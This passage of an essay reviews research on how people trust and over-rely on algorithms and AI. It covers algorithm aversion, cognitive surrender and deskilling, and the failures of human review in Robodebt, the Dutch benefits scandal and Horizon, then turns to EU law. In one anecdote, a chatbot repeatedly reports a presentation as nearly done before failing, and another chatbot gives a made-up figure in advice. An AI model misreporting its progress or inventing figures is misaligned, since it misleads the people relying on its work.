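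Some participants made 15 practice forecasts and saw how close they had come. Others saw the model's results, both sets, or neither. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine a bonus of up to $10. The model's forecasts earned $1.78 on average, and the participants' own earned $1.38.

People who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it, because they had seen it make mistakes. On a scale from 1 to 5, average confidence in the model was 3.04 in the group that saw no results and 2.49 in the group that saw only the model's results. People's confidence in themselves did not fall significantly when they saw their own mistakes, which were larger than the model's.

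The same thing happened when people ranked US states by airline passengers, although their errors were nearly twice as large as the model's. Across the five experiments, 83% of the people who were shown both sets of results saw the model do better. In three of the four experiments with a comparison group, even these people chose the model less often than people who had not seen it perform. In the fourth, the difference could have been due to chance.

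Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, seemed to find the opposite. They asked 202 people to guess a man's weight from a photograph, gave them all the same advice, 163 pounds, and let them guess again. Some read that the advice came from an algorithm, and others that it came from people in an earlier study. Both were true, because the figure was an average of other people's guesses and averaging is a simple algorithm.

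The researchers measured how far people moved towards the advice:

weight on advice = (final guess − first guess)/(advice − first guess)

People who thought the advice came from an algorithm moved their guesses 45% of the way toward it on average, compared with 30% for those who thought it came from people. For someone who first guessed 143 pounds and was advised 163, moving 45% of the way meant changing the guess to 152. Logg and her colleagues got similar results when participants predicted the rank of pop songs and whether one stranger would find another attractive. They also asked 119 researchers to predict the result of the attraction experiment, and on average the researchers expected people to prefer human advice.

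The two sets of findings are compatible because Dietvorst and his colleagues studied how people respond after seeing an algorithm make mistakes, whereas Logg's participants had no feedback. People in the 2015 experiments who had seen no results also either preferred the model or were about equally divided.

People's trust in an algorithm also depends on whom it is compared with. When Logg and colleagues reused the airline task without feedback, 88% of participants chose the algorithm over another person, but only 66% chose it over themselves. So some apparent distrust of machines is people's high opinion of their own judgement. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) cites another reason for conflicting results, which is that the way researchers describe the human and the algorithm affects how competent each seems.

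Later reviews found that reactions to AI depend heavily on the task. MIT Sloan describes a meta-analysis of more than 160 studies with over 80,000 participants. Jackson Lu, who co-wrote it, explains in MIT's *How we really judge AI* that people prefer AI only if they think it is more capable than humans and see no need for personal treatment; otherwise they prefer a human. *AI Receptivity or AI Adoption Breadth?* (2026) cites earlier research that found reactions also depend on whether the decision went in the person's favour.

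Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) combined 440 results from 76,142 people and found a slight average aversion to AI, of about a fifth of a standard deviation. If the answers follow bell curves, a randomly chosen response to a human would be more favourable than a randomly chosen response to AI about 56% of the time. They also argue that consumers' resistance is changing rapidly and often reflects how researchers study it. This does not look like a general faith in computation, though a minority could have such faith despite the average.

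### When reliance is excessive

Over-trust means relying on an AI more than is justified by its accuracy relative to one's own. This is the usual term, although it describes reliance and doesn't require believing that the machine means well.

People can prefer an algorithm's advice to a person's without over-trusting the algorithm in this sense. In another of Logg's experiments, some participants received advice from an algorithm based on 314 people's guesses. They had little reason to think their own single guess was better, so they should have adopted the advice almost entirely, but they moved only about a third of the way towards it. Others received the guess of one randomly chosen person and moved about a quarter of the way towards it, when halfway would have been best.

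Professionals can also give too little weight to advice from algorithms. Seventy US national security professionals gave little weight to advice from any source when they forecast events such as the start of the Brexit process. When the advice came from an algorithm, their forecasts were less accurate than those of laypeople, who gave it more weight.

High reliance on AI doesn't by itself show that people rely on it too much. Suppose two pharmacists each answer 100 questions about drug interactions. Each would get 80 right unaided, but both always accept their software's answer. The first pharmacist's software is right 95 times, which adds 15 correct answers. The second's is right 70 times, which loses 10. Both pharmacists accept every wrong answer their software gives, but only the second relies on it too much overall.

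Even the first pharmacist might rely on the good software too much for some questions. Say ten of the 100 questions are about herbal remedies, and the software gets six of these right while the pharmacist would get nine. The software gets 89 of the other 90 right. A pharmacist who followed it on everything except herbal remedies would get 98 questions right, instead of the 95 they would get by always following it.

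This requires knowing where the software is weak. Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025), in *Autonomy by Design*, argue that AI systems seldom give people the signs they need to recognize such weaknesses. A radiologist who sees that a patient is not holding their breath during an MRI scan knows that the image will be poor. But an AI system's wrong answers may look exactly like its right ones, so the user has only a general idea of how reliable it is. If the pharmacist had no way of finding out about the herbal remedies, following the software in every case was a reasonable policy, though not the best one.

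People can also misjudge their own ability when they compare it with the AI's. According to the subtitle of *Knowing About Knowing*, an "illusion of human competence" can hinder appropriate reliance on AI. A pharmacist who wrongly believes they get 97 questions right will think the good software is making them less accurate.

### Who treats AI as an authority

An epistemic authority is a source whose word people accept without checking the reasons. Milella and Cabitza (2026), in *Perceiving AI as an Epistemic Authority or Algority*, surveyed 610 people in Italy to find out who is ready to treat AI this way. In one scenario, respondents imagined being tried for a crime they had not committed. They could choose a judge, a jury, an AI that calculated the probability of their guilt, or a combination such as a panel of judges using the AI. Other scenarios involved a job interview, a mortgage,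 and a satnav that disagreed with a friend's directions.

People who trusted automation more were more willing to defer to AI, but the relationship was weak. The strongest correlation, with willingness to let AI replace experts, was 0.26, which leaves about 93% of the variation unexplained. Milella and Cabitza doubt that the differences would be noticeable in practice. People who had more respect for authority in general were not more willing to defer to AI and were, if anything, slightly less willing to have an AI judge them in the criminal case.

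For sensitive decisions, the respondents tended to prefer a human who uses AI. This contradicts the sufficiency claim, since they wanted a person to add something to the computed answer. But the survey began among computer science students, who passed it on to others, and over 60% of the respondents were under 26. It also ended in January 2024, and its cases were hypothetical.

Another hypothesis is that people turn to AI because other people have let them down. Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas (2025), in *Trust in AI emerges from distrust in humans*, call this "deferred trust". They asked 55 Colombian students whom they would go to for guidance in 30 situations, choosing from an AI chatbot, a voice assistant, a peer, an adult and a priest. The students chose the adult 35% of the time and the chatbot 28%. They mostly chose the chatbot for factual matters, such as the year the light bulb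 was invented, and humans for social and moral ones.

Students with less trust in priests, peers and adults were more likely to choose the chatbot, but this is weak evidence for the claim in the paper's title. In the three situations the researchers analysed most closely, their statistical model distinguished a student who chose AI from one who didn't only 54% to 63% of the time, when guessing would achieve 50%. They also measured trust in people and trust in AI at about the same time, so they could not show that one caused the other.

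A much larger survey points the other way. *Beyond the machine* (Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara, 2026) surveyed 3,235 people in Japan and the United Kingdom in November 2024. In both countries, people who trusted the government, university scientists and other people more also trusted AI more. After adjusting for other attitudes, each additional point of trust in scientists on a seven-point scale was associated with about a quarter of a point more trust in AI in Japan, and a tenth of a point more in the UK.

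The two studies measured different things, which may explain their conflicting results. A student who chose the chatbot had to reject four other guides, so the experiment made trust in AI compete with trust in humans. People in the larger survey rated AI, scientists and the government separately, and could rate all three highly. Some people probably trust most sources more than others do, but will still choose a machine when they have a particular reason to doubt the human available.

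Trust in AI was low in this survey. On a scale from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("completely"), it averaged 3.41 in Japan and 2.48 in the UK. British respondents' trust in university scientists averaged 4.76. If these respondents accept the objectivity claim, they still report low trust in AI.

### Whether trust is growing

Each of these three studies covers a single period, so they cannot show whether trust is rising. The Pew Research Center has asked Americans since 2021 whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more excited or more concerned. The share who were more concerned rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in 2023 and was 50% in 2025.

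A person can worry about AI because they find it accurate, so concern does not necessarily mean distrust. A team led by Nicole Gillespie at the University of Melbourne, working with the consulting firm KPMG, asked people in 17 countries directly about trust, shortly before the release of ChatGPT in 2022 and again around the end of 2024. Trust in AI fell between the surveys, although more people were using it.

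People's stated trust in AI therefore does not appear to have risen every year in this period, though they don't necessarily rely on it less. Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, followed 51 people in the United States, Germany and Singapore who used chatbots every day. The researchers, several of whom work at Google, collected diaries, interviewed the participants and watched them at home and at work.

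One business owner asked a chatbot to prepare a presentation for investors. It repeatedly reported that the work was nearly done, then failed ten hours before the meeting, so she had to make the presentation herself. She kept using chatbots because she felt they had helped her with more important things, such as leaving a religious cult. A medical student who had received a made-up figure in some investment advice was also unmoved, saying that his trust couldn't be broken because he had never had any.

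This looks like the reverse of algorithm aversion, but the study included only people who still used chatbots daily, so it missed anyone who had given up after a bad mistake. The participants also had more to gain than a better forecast, since they valued the time they saved and the confidence they felt. Beacock and colleagues warn that feeling more capable may not make people more capable in the long run.

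Surveys of trust are a poor guide to how much people rely on AI to make decisions, because a person can call AI unreliable in a questionnaire and still copy its answer soon afterwards.

### Cognitive surrender

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) observed people's reliance on AI directly. They call it "cognitive surrender" when people adopt an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny, overriding both intuition and deliberation. This resembles automation bias, which also affects officials and other professionals.

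The three experiments had 1,372 participants and used a version of the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles with tempting wrong answers. In the best-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people answer 10 cents, which would make the bat $1.10 and the total $1.20.

Some participants could consult an AI assistant, and did so for more than half of the puzzles. They didn't know that the researchers had arranged for it to be right on some puzzles and wrong on others. In the first experiment, accuracy was about 25 percentage points higher than without AI when the assistant was right, and about 15 points lower when it was wrong. People with access to AI were also more confident, even after errors, which probably makes them less likely to check a wrong answer.

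The Next Web's *Wharton researchers coined 'cognitive surrender'* leads with the finding that people accepted wrong AI answers 80% of the time. The first pharmacist accepted 100% of the software's wrong answers and was still better off, so the 80% figure can't establish over-trust without further information.

By comparison, participants who consulted the assistant followed it about 93% of the time when it was right. They were therefore only slightly better at spotting wrong answers than if they had accepted answers at random.

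The gains and losses in accuracy also show when access to the assistant would help overall. If it is right on a share *q* of the puzzles, and people keep using it in the same way, the average change in percentage points is

25*q* − 15(1 − *q*) = 40*q* − 15.

This is positive when *q* is above 0.375. People would gain 5 points on average with an assistant that was right half the time, and 21 with one that was right 90% of the time. By this measure, even quite careless reliance on a mediocre assistant would be better than working alone.

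We can still reasonably call some of this over-trust. A person can check the answer to the bat-and-ball puzzle in a few seconds by adding two numbers, so participants could often have caught the assistant's mistakes easily but didn't. Some of them would have got the puzzle right without asking the assistant. The same behaviour would be easier to defend on a question the user couldn't check.

Shaw and Nave tested whether the pattern would persist under different conditions. In one experiment they put people under time pressure, and in another they paid them for each correct answer and told them how they had done. These changes affected performance, but faulty AI answers still reduced accuracy. People who trusted AI more were more likely to surrender to it, as were people who enjoyed thinking less or scored lower on a reasoning test. Stated trust therefore predicts some reliance, even if it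 is a poor guide to how much people rely on AI overall.

Shaw and Nave conclude more broadly that AI is now a third system of thought alongside fast intuition and slow deliberation. Wharton Executive Education (2026) reports their view that it influences today's decisions as much as the other two. The experiments don't establish this, because a student who copied a confident classmate would show the same pattern. Researchers would need to compare AI with equally fluent human advice. The puzzles also had a single right answer and little at stake, and people may behave differently when they choose a treatment or decide whether to release a prisoner.

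### Skills lost and gained

Relying on AI can be the right choice for each decision and still harm users if it weakens the skills they would need without it. Losing those skills would also make over-trust harder to detect, because people judge a machine's answers partly by their own knowledge.

The most discussed evidence comes from colonoscopy. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish clinics that had introduced AI software to highlight possible growths on the screen. They looked at 1,443 examinations that experienced doctors performed without the software, in the three months before it was introduced and the three months after. The share of patients in whom doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

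That is six fewer patients in every 100, which would be serious if the software caused it. But the study compared two periods, and other things may have changed between them, such as the mix of patients. The clinics also did many more colonoscopies in the second period, so the doctors may have been more tired or hurried.

Lost skill is a less certain explanation because doctors who had the software's help in the second period also found adenomas less often than before, in 25.3% of patients. If only the doctors' unaided skill had changed, one would expect the assisted rate to be at least as high as the earlier rate, unless three months of use had done more damage than the software could make up for. A stronger test would randomly assign doctors to use the software or go without it for several months, and then have them all examine similar patients unaided.

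Evidence from other professions has similar weaknesses. Buijsman and colleagues cite financial professionals who reported knowing less about their customers as they relied more on AI, but this finding depends on self-reports. They also cite evidence that auditors who had worked mainly with support software did worse at audit tasks than peers with similar experience, but the auditors' firms may have differed in other ways.

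Buijsman and colleagues also describe students who gave feedback on each other's work. Their comments were concrete and relevant when they had prompts from an AI tool, but became shorter and more generic when the researchers removed it. This shows dependence rather than a loss of skill, since the students may never have been able to write better comments by themselves.

Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) found that an ordinary chatbot harmed learning in an experiment with nearly 1,000 students at a Turkish high school. Students who used the chatbot to practise mathematics did 48% better in practice than students without one, but 17% worse in a later exam in which nobody could use AI. Other students used a version that gave hints written with teachers' help and held back the answers. They did 127% better in practice than the students without AI, and about as well in the exam.

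Go players seem to have gained a skill from AI that they keep when they play without it. Minkyu Shin and colleagues (2023) examined more than 5.8 million moves by professionals between 1950 and 2021. After AI began to beat the best humans, the players' decisions improved markedly and they made more moves that nobody had tried before. This study is observational too, but the timing is consistent with players learning from AI, and they had a clear way to do so. They could study the program's moves between games, and then had to find their own at the board.

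Like the students who were given only hints, the Go players still had to think for themselves. A user who asks for a finished answer doesn't get that practice. Buijsman and colleagues point out that this loss doesn't always matter. Few people regret that calculators have weakened their mental arithmetic, and a programmer who writes worse code alone but better code with AI may be happy with that. The loss matters more when a person has to work without the machine or is responsible for catching its mistakes.

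## What happens when a person is meant to check the machine

The usual remedy for digital scientism is human review, which requires a person to examine an automated output before or after it takes effect. Its supporters want the reviewer to catch the machine's mistakes and to bring back deliberation by weighing reasons the calculation left out. A reviewer can do one without the other. For example, a clerk can correct a typing error in an applicant's income without considering whether income should decide the case.

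### Robodebt

From 2015 to 2019, the Australian government ran a scheme, popularly known as Robodebt, to recover overpaid welfare benefits. People on benefits had to report their earnings every fortnight, and the Department of Human Services suspected that many had reported too little. A public inquiry, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), examined how the department responded. barnoldlaw's *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) reproduces much of the inquiry's overview.

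The department had long compared people's reports with the figures that employers gave the tax office, but it treated a mismatch only as a reason to investigate. Compliance officers reviewed about 20,000 of the most suspicious cases a year. They checked the file, contacted the person and, if questions remained, required the employer to provide more detailed pay information.

Robodebt replaced most of this work with a calculation:

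1. The system compared a person's reported earnings with the employer's figure.
2. If the two differed, the department asked the person to explain the difference online.
3. If the person didn't reply, gave an explanation it rejected, or agreed with the employer's figure, the system divided that figure evenly among the fortnights in the period the employer had stated, which was often the whole tax year.
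4. The department treated the average as the person's real income in each fortnight, worked out how much benefit that income would have allowed, and demanded the rest back. It could add a 10% penalty.

Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the tax year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other 13 fortnights, truthfully reporting no income. Her employer has told the tax office only that it paid her A$26,000 that year. The system divides this by 26 and treats her as earning A$1,000 every fortnight, including those when she earned nothing.

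In a simplified example, a benefit of A$600 a fortnight falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$200. A fortnightly income of A$1,000 would reduce it by A$400. For 13 fortnights, the department would claim back A$5,200, and the penalty would raise this to A$5,720, even though she owes nothing.

The A$26,000 and the division are both correct. The mistake is assuming that she earned the money evenly. Another person might have earned A$1,000 every fortnight all year and hidden it while claiming benefit, and the annual figure would be the same. Only something like payslips can distinguish an honest claimant from a dishonest one. Australian law based the benefit on what people earned in each fortnight because the benefit was meant to help them when they had little.

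Uneven earnings were normal among the people the scheme targeted. Peter Whiteford, a professor who analysed government data for the inquiry, found that almost nobody with income had completely stable earnings, according to ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken robodebt debts*. In an article for Austaxpolicy, he singles out students because the academic year doesn't match the tax year.

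Robodebt also required people to prove that they didn't owe a debt, whereas officers had once needed evidence that they did. Proof sometimes meant payslips from five years earlier, but the department's own website had advised keeping payslips for six months, and some employers had gone out of business. To make people respond online, the department left its compliance team's telephone number off the letters.

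Many letters went to old addresses. In trials in 2015, only about 40% of people made contact, so the department could expect to use averaging on most of the others. Some people who logged on confirmed the annual figure because it was right, but were not warned that the department would then average it and bill them. The bills did not explain the calculation.

In September 2016 the department went from a trial with about 1,000 people to sending 20,000 notices a week, as many as the number of files its officers used to review in a year. By late January 2017 it had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those who had been through the online system.

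### Why the checks on Robodebt failed

People checked Robodebt at several levels. In 2015 staff ran a manual version of the scheme, but they still relied on the tax office's figures when somebody didn't respond. An officer who checked the woman's case this way would have correctly found that A$26,000 divided by 26 is A$1,000, but the error was in the rule, which it was the officer's job to apply.

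Staff who dealt with complaints sometimes had little power to change anything. barnoldlaw (2022) reproduces evidence to an earlier inquiry from someone who had asked Centrelink, the government's benefits service, why debt collectors were calling a woman. Staff first thought the calls were a scam. Later they said that a computer was starting the calls, which "can't be overridden", and that the best they could do was reduce what she had to repay.

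More senior checks failed too. In 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services warned that averaging might not be consistent with the law, but the proposal that went to cabinet did not mention averaging. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, reported in 2017 that the system raised accurate debts based on the information available. Ministers cited this report as proof that the scheme was lawful. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that one official had intentionally misled colleagues preparing the cabinet proposal, and that another had intentionally misled the Ombudsman.

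Some people appealed, and members of an independent tribunal cancelled their debts because an average could not prove what a person had earned in a particular fortnight. The department corrected those cases but kept averaging everyone else's income. The tribunal did not publish its first-level decisions, which made them easier to ignore.

The government stopped relying on averages alone in November 2019, after its Solicitor-General advised that they could not establish a debt. It later repaid A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off A$1.751 billion in debts. In June 2026 a court approved a further A$475 million for about 125,000 people. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. The government had expected the wider package of measures to save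 A$1.7 billion. The article also reports that some victims went without food or died by suicide.

Robodebt's authority came from official tax records, from the government's power to collect money, and from people's inability to see how the department had reached its figure. It cannot have come from sophistication, since the calculation was a division that anyone could do on paper. The scheme was self-sufficient decision-making without digital scientism, because there is little sign that officials thought computation superior to human judgement. They wanted the savings, which depended on leaving people out of the process.

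IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* quotes a lawyer, Raymond Sun, who notes that Robodebt was not technically AI and says the inquiry's key message was that "there should have been a human in the loop". He is right if that human is someone like the old compliance officers, who could demand evidence from an employer and decide that there was no debt, but a person who could only confirm the sum would have made no difference.

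### The Dutch benefits scandal and Horizon

The Dutch tax authority used a risk model to select childcare benefit applications for closer review. Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021) explains that a civil servant had to examine each flagged file by hand but had no information about why the score was high. The reviewer therefore knew that the family was under suspicion but not what to check. The model flagged people without Dutch nationality more often, but reviewers could not object to this if they couldn't see it.

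The model was only one of the causes. The authority also demanded large repayments for small paperwork mistakes, and tens of thousands of parents faced accusations. Dutch News' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024) describes a parliamentary inquiry that also blamed politicians and the press for creating hype about fraud.

Correcting the injustice has also been difficult. NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026) reports on a newspaper investigation, which found that at least 20,000 parents had received compensation although they were not really victims. Reviewing cases years later can evidently lead to the opposite error.

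In the British case, the reviewers were judges and juries. The Post Office began installing Horizon accounting software in its branches in 1999. When Horizon showed a shortfall, the Post Office held the sub-postmaster who ran the branch responsible. Courts convicted more than 900 sub-postmasters of offences such as theft and false accounting in cases involving Horizon's figures. In 2019 the High Court found that faults in the software could have caused shortfalls, and in 2024 Parliament passed a law to overturn hundreds of the convictions.

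A criminal trial is one of the most thorough forms of human review, since the accused has a lawyer, a hearing and a right of appeal. But English courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence that it wasn't. The Post Office and Fujitsu, which made Horizon, held most of the evidence about its faults. Even with the protections of a trial, a sub-postmaster therefore had to find a fault in a system they could not inspect.

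### Automation bias and selective adherence

Reviewers may follow a machine's advice even when other available evidence shows that it is wrong, a tendency called automation bias. They can also miss a problem because the machine didn't raise an alarm. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites a 1999 aviation study by Linda Skitka and colleagues, in which people followed automated recommendations they would not have made themselves and cross-checked less when they had automation.

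In 2023, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues found that radiologists were much less accurate when they were given wrong suggestions. They asked 27 radiologists to assess mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, and made some of the suggestions wrong on purpose. Very experienced radiologists chose the right category for 82% of the images when the suggestion was right, and for 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80% and 20%. The radiologists did not read the images unaided, so we can't tell exactly how many mistakes the suggestions caused.

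Other research on experts is more reassuring. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine recruited online workers for tasks in which they had no stake or expertise, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. All four that found no bias used experts on tasks like those in their real jobs. The survey suggests that many participants in the earlier studies had no incentive to check the machine properly. If so, the findings of bias may still apply to an official with five minutes for each file in a stack.

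*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares 1,592 members of the American public with cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. Participants made an identification, saw an AI's advice, and could then change their answer. The public followed wrong advice in 9% of trials and the cadets in 3.9%. These rates may be low partly because participants had to answer before seeing the advice. The experiment did not test whether people miss problems that the AI fails to mention.

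Reviewers may also accept advice when it fits what they already believe, which Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023) call selective adherence. In one of their Dutch experiments, the 904 participants were more likely to follow advice when it matched a stereotype about the group of the person it concerned. It made no significant difference whether the advice came from an algorithm or a human expert. Another experiment, with 1,345 civil servants shortly after the childcare benefits scandal, did not clearly repeat the result, perhaps because the scandal had made officials more careful.

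*Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges and algorithms, cites a similar finding from American sentencing. Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac studied when judges departed from an algorithm's advice, and found that a convicted person's age, marital status, employment and race all predicted these departures. Black people tended to receive longer sentences. The concern here is that judges brought their own prejudice into the cases where they did not follow the algorithm, which is a different problem from automation bias, where they would follow it too often.

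### When overriding makes decisions worse

Human review can lower accuracy even if the reviewer catches many of the machine's errors, because the reviewer also overturns some correct outputs. Suppose a machine answers a yes-or-no question correctly in a share *a* of cases. A reviewer overturns a share *w* of its wrong answers and a share *r* of its right ones. Accuracy after the review is

*a*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *a*)*w*.

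The review therefore improves accuracy only if

*w*/*r* > *a*/(1 − *a*).

If a reviewer overturns half of a machine's wrong answers and a tenth of its right ones, the review raises accuracy from 70% to 78% for a less accurate machine but lowers it from 90% to 86% for a more accurate one. To improve on a machine that is right 90% of the time, a reviewer must be more than nine times as likely to overturn a wrong answer as a right one. For a machine that is right 99% of the time, the reviewer must be more than 99 times as likely.

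Lower overall accuracy may still be acceptable if the reviewer prevents the worst errors. For instance, a benefits office might reasonably miss several small overpayments to avoid one false accusation of fraud. But it should count both kinds of error rather than assume that a human check always helps.

Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang studied overrides in American bail decisions. They found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of these judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm. They seemed to make more use of relevant information that the algorithm lacked, and to react less to striking events. This fits Grove and Meehl's suggestion that people should override a formula only occasionally, when they know something decisive that it leaves out.

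People vary in how well they choose which outputs to overturn. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) cites an experiment by Sele and Chugunova in which human monitors were less likely to intervene on the least accurate recommendations. Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues found that child welfare workers in Pennsylvania did better. When a technical fault made a screening tool show some wrong risk scores, the workers were less likely to follow those scores. They had other information about each family, so they did not depend on the score alone.

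*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) provides the broadest evidence, a meta-analysis of 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people working alone, but about a quarter of a standard deviation worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. The losses came in decision-making tasks, while tasks that involved creating something showed more promise.

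People and AI working together tended to do better than either alone when people were better at the task, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. In one experiment on recognising birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. In another, on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. This may be because people who are good at a task are also good at telling when the AI has made a mistake.

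Whether to compare a doctor assisted by AI with the doctor alone or with the AI alone depends on what the hospital does now. If its doctors work alone, it would gain from giving them an AI that makes them more accurate, even if the AI would do better without them, but if it already relies on the AI, it could lose accuracy by adding a doctor to check it. The experiments date from 2020 to 2023, and AI has since overtaken people at many more tasks. If the pattern in those experiments still holds, routine review will reduce accuracy more often than it did then.

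Another way to combine people with AI is to collect their answers separately. Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses of over 2,100 written cases. Groups that mixed people and AI models were more accurate than groups of either alone, because people and models made different errors, which tended to cancel out. A reviewer who sees the AI's answer first may repeat its errors, which removes this advantage.

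### What European law requires

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. When the basis is a contract or consent, the person can still ask for a human to intervene, give their own view and contest the decision. The regulation has applied since May 2018.

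European data protection law restricts decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so an organisation can argue that a human made the decision if an employee approves each output with a click. Regulators say that the person must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and that a token gesture isn't enough. But an applicant who is refused usually can't tell how long anyone spent on the file.

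The EU's Court of Justice closed part of this gap in December 2023. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave it a poor score for her. SCHUFA argued that it only produced the score and that the lender made the decision. The court ruled that producing a score can be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. If the court had agreed with SCHUFA, the woman would have had little protection, because the agency's scoring would not have counted as a decision and the lender could not have explained the score.

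The judgment doesn't settle how strong the reliance has to be. A bank may say that its staff also look at salary and savings, even if they almost always refuse people with low scores. A regulator could count how often the staff depart from the score, but if they follow it in 98 cases out of 100, they may be approving it automatically, or they may have checked each case and found the score to be right. The regulator would learn more from cases in which other evidence clearly contradicted the score.

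Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output, which the Act calls automation bias. Organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

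These duties do not apply yet. They were due in August 2026 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include credit scoring and decisions about public benefits. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported the final approval of changes to the Act in June. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for Annex III systems, with the oversight requirements unchanged. Duties to tell people that they are dealing with an AI did take effect in August 2026. Raposo (2026), who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, considers the changes more cosmetic than real in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, because they mainly provide more time. For now, a European who wants a human to reconsider an automated refusal has to rely mostly on the GDPR and national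 law.

Article 14 will have weaknesses when it applies. A company can warn reviewers about automation bias without measuring whether they catch any errors, and knowing about the bias doesn't necessarily remove it. The AI Act's preamble also excludes systems that only carry out rules written entirely by people, so a European Robodebt would probably fall outside the Act. Article 22 of the GDPR would be more useful because it covers automated processing, however simple the calculation.

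### What makes review real

Proper review takes time, which is often what automation was supposed to save. If an officer had spent half an hour on each of Robodebt's 20,000 weekly notices, the department would have needed 10,000 hours a week, or about 270 full-time staff. An authority without enough staff for this could send fewer notices, as the department used to, and review the cases where an error is most likely or would do most harm, but it should not count a glance at each file as a check.

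Reviewers who record their own view before they see the machine's output are less likely to copy it, but this takes longer than approving a finished answer. An organisation could require reviewers to do this for a random sample of cases and use the sample to estimate how often the staff and the machine disagree.

Reviewers also need information. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends giving them the system's confidence, its limits and the factors behind an output at the moment of decision. The Dutch officials did not have this information. Even an explanation of the output may not be enough. A Robodebt officer could have understood the averaging perfectly and still needed a payslip to tell whether a debt was real. Reviewers therefore need access to evidence that the machine has not used, and a way to obtain more.

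The same work recommends training reviewers on cases in which the machine is known to be wrong. After training, managers can mix cases with known answers into the ordinary workload to estimate how often each reviewer overturns wrong outputs and how often right ones. They can then tell whether the review improves accuracy and which reviewers should have more freedom to override.

A button on a screen isn't enough to give reviewers the authority to depart from the output. If managers judge staff by the number of files they close, every override puts the reviewer at a disadvantage, as it did the recruiter who had to write a memo. Public blame can instead discourage reviewers from following the AI. *Reciprocal trust and distrust in artificial intelligence systems* (Maggetti, 2026) cites experiments in which, when a sentence turned out to be a mistake, people placed extra blame on judges who had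 used AI advice. An employer that wants honest review should treat a wrong override and a wrong approval alike.

Reviewers need a way to challenge the rule as well as the individual result. An officer who finds ten false debts has reason to doubt income averaging, but correcting those ten files leaves the method in place. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended that managers have a process for reviewing and responding to feedback from front-line staff. Human review can then restore deliberation, because someone with the power to stop the scheme has to hear why it is failing and decide whether to continue it.

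People need to be able to appeal to someone outside the organisation. The Royal Commission recommended a clear path to review for anyone affected by an automated decision, a plain explanation of how the process works, and publication of the rules and algorithms so that independent experts can examine them. It also wanted the government to consider creating a body to audit automated decisions. Maggetti uses a term from Johann Laux's work, "institutionalized distrust", for the general approach of building checks into the rules because both people and machines will fail.

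Robodebt's victims could appeal, and some won, but a right of appeal is not effective on its own. Decisions also have to be public and apply to everyone in the same position, so the Royal Commission wanted the tribunal's successor to publish significant first-level decisions. It also said the government should generally not collect a debt while somebody is disputing it. But about 60% of the people in the 2015 trials never made contact, so an authority also has to check the cases of people who don't reply before it sends them a bill.

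## Which decisions can be left to a machine

An organisation can't have someone rework every computed answer, so it has to decide which ones to accept as they are. Several philosophers argue that relying on a machine is justified when certain conditions hold, though they disagree about what the conditions are. Their position lies between accepting every answer on faith and refusing them all on principle.

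### Evidence that an algorithm is reliable

Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, calls his version computational reliabilism. It holds that a person is justified in believing an algorithm's output if the algorithm is reliable, meaning that it produces true outputs most of the time. "True" here means adequate for the purpose. Reliability is a tendency, so it covers both the algorithm's record and how it would perform in suitable new cases.

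Many philosophers and computer scientists look inside the algorithm for justification for believing its output. They want to see how its data and variables led to that output, for example by using software that shows which of a patient's symptoms counted towards a prediction of flu. Durán objects that this can show what the algorithm did without showing that anyone should believe the result. Tracing the output in this way is also often impossible, because nobody can follow every step in a large model.

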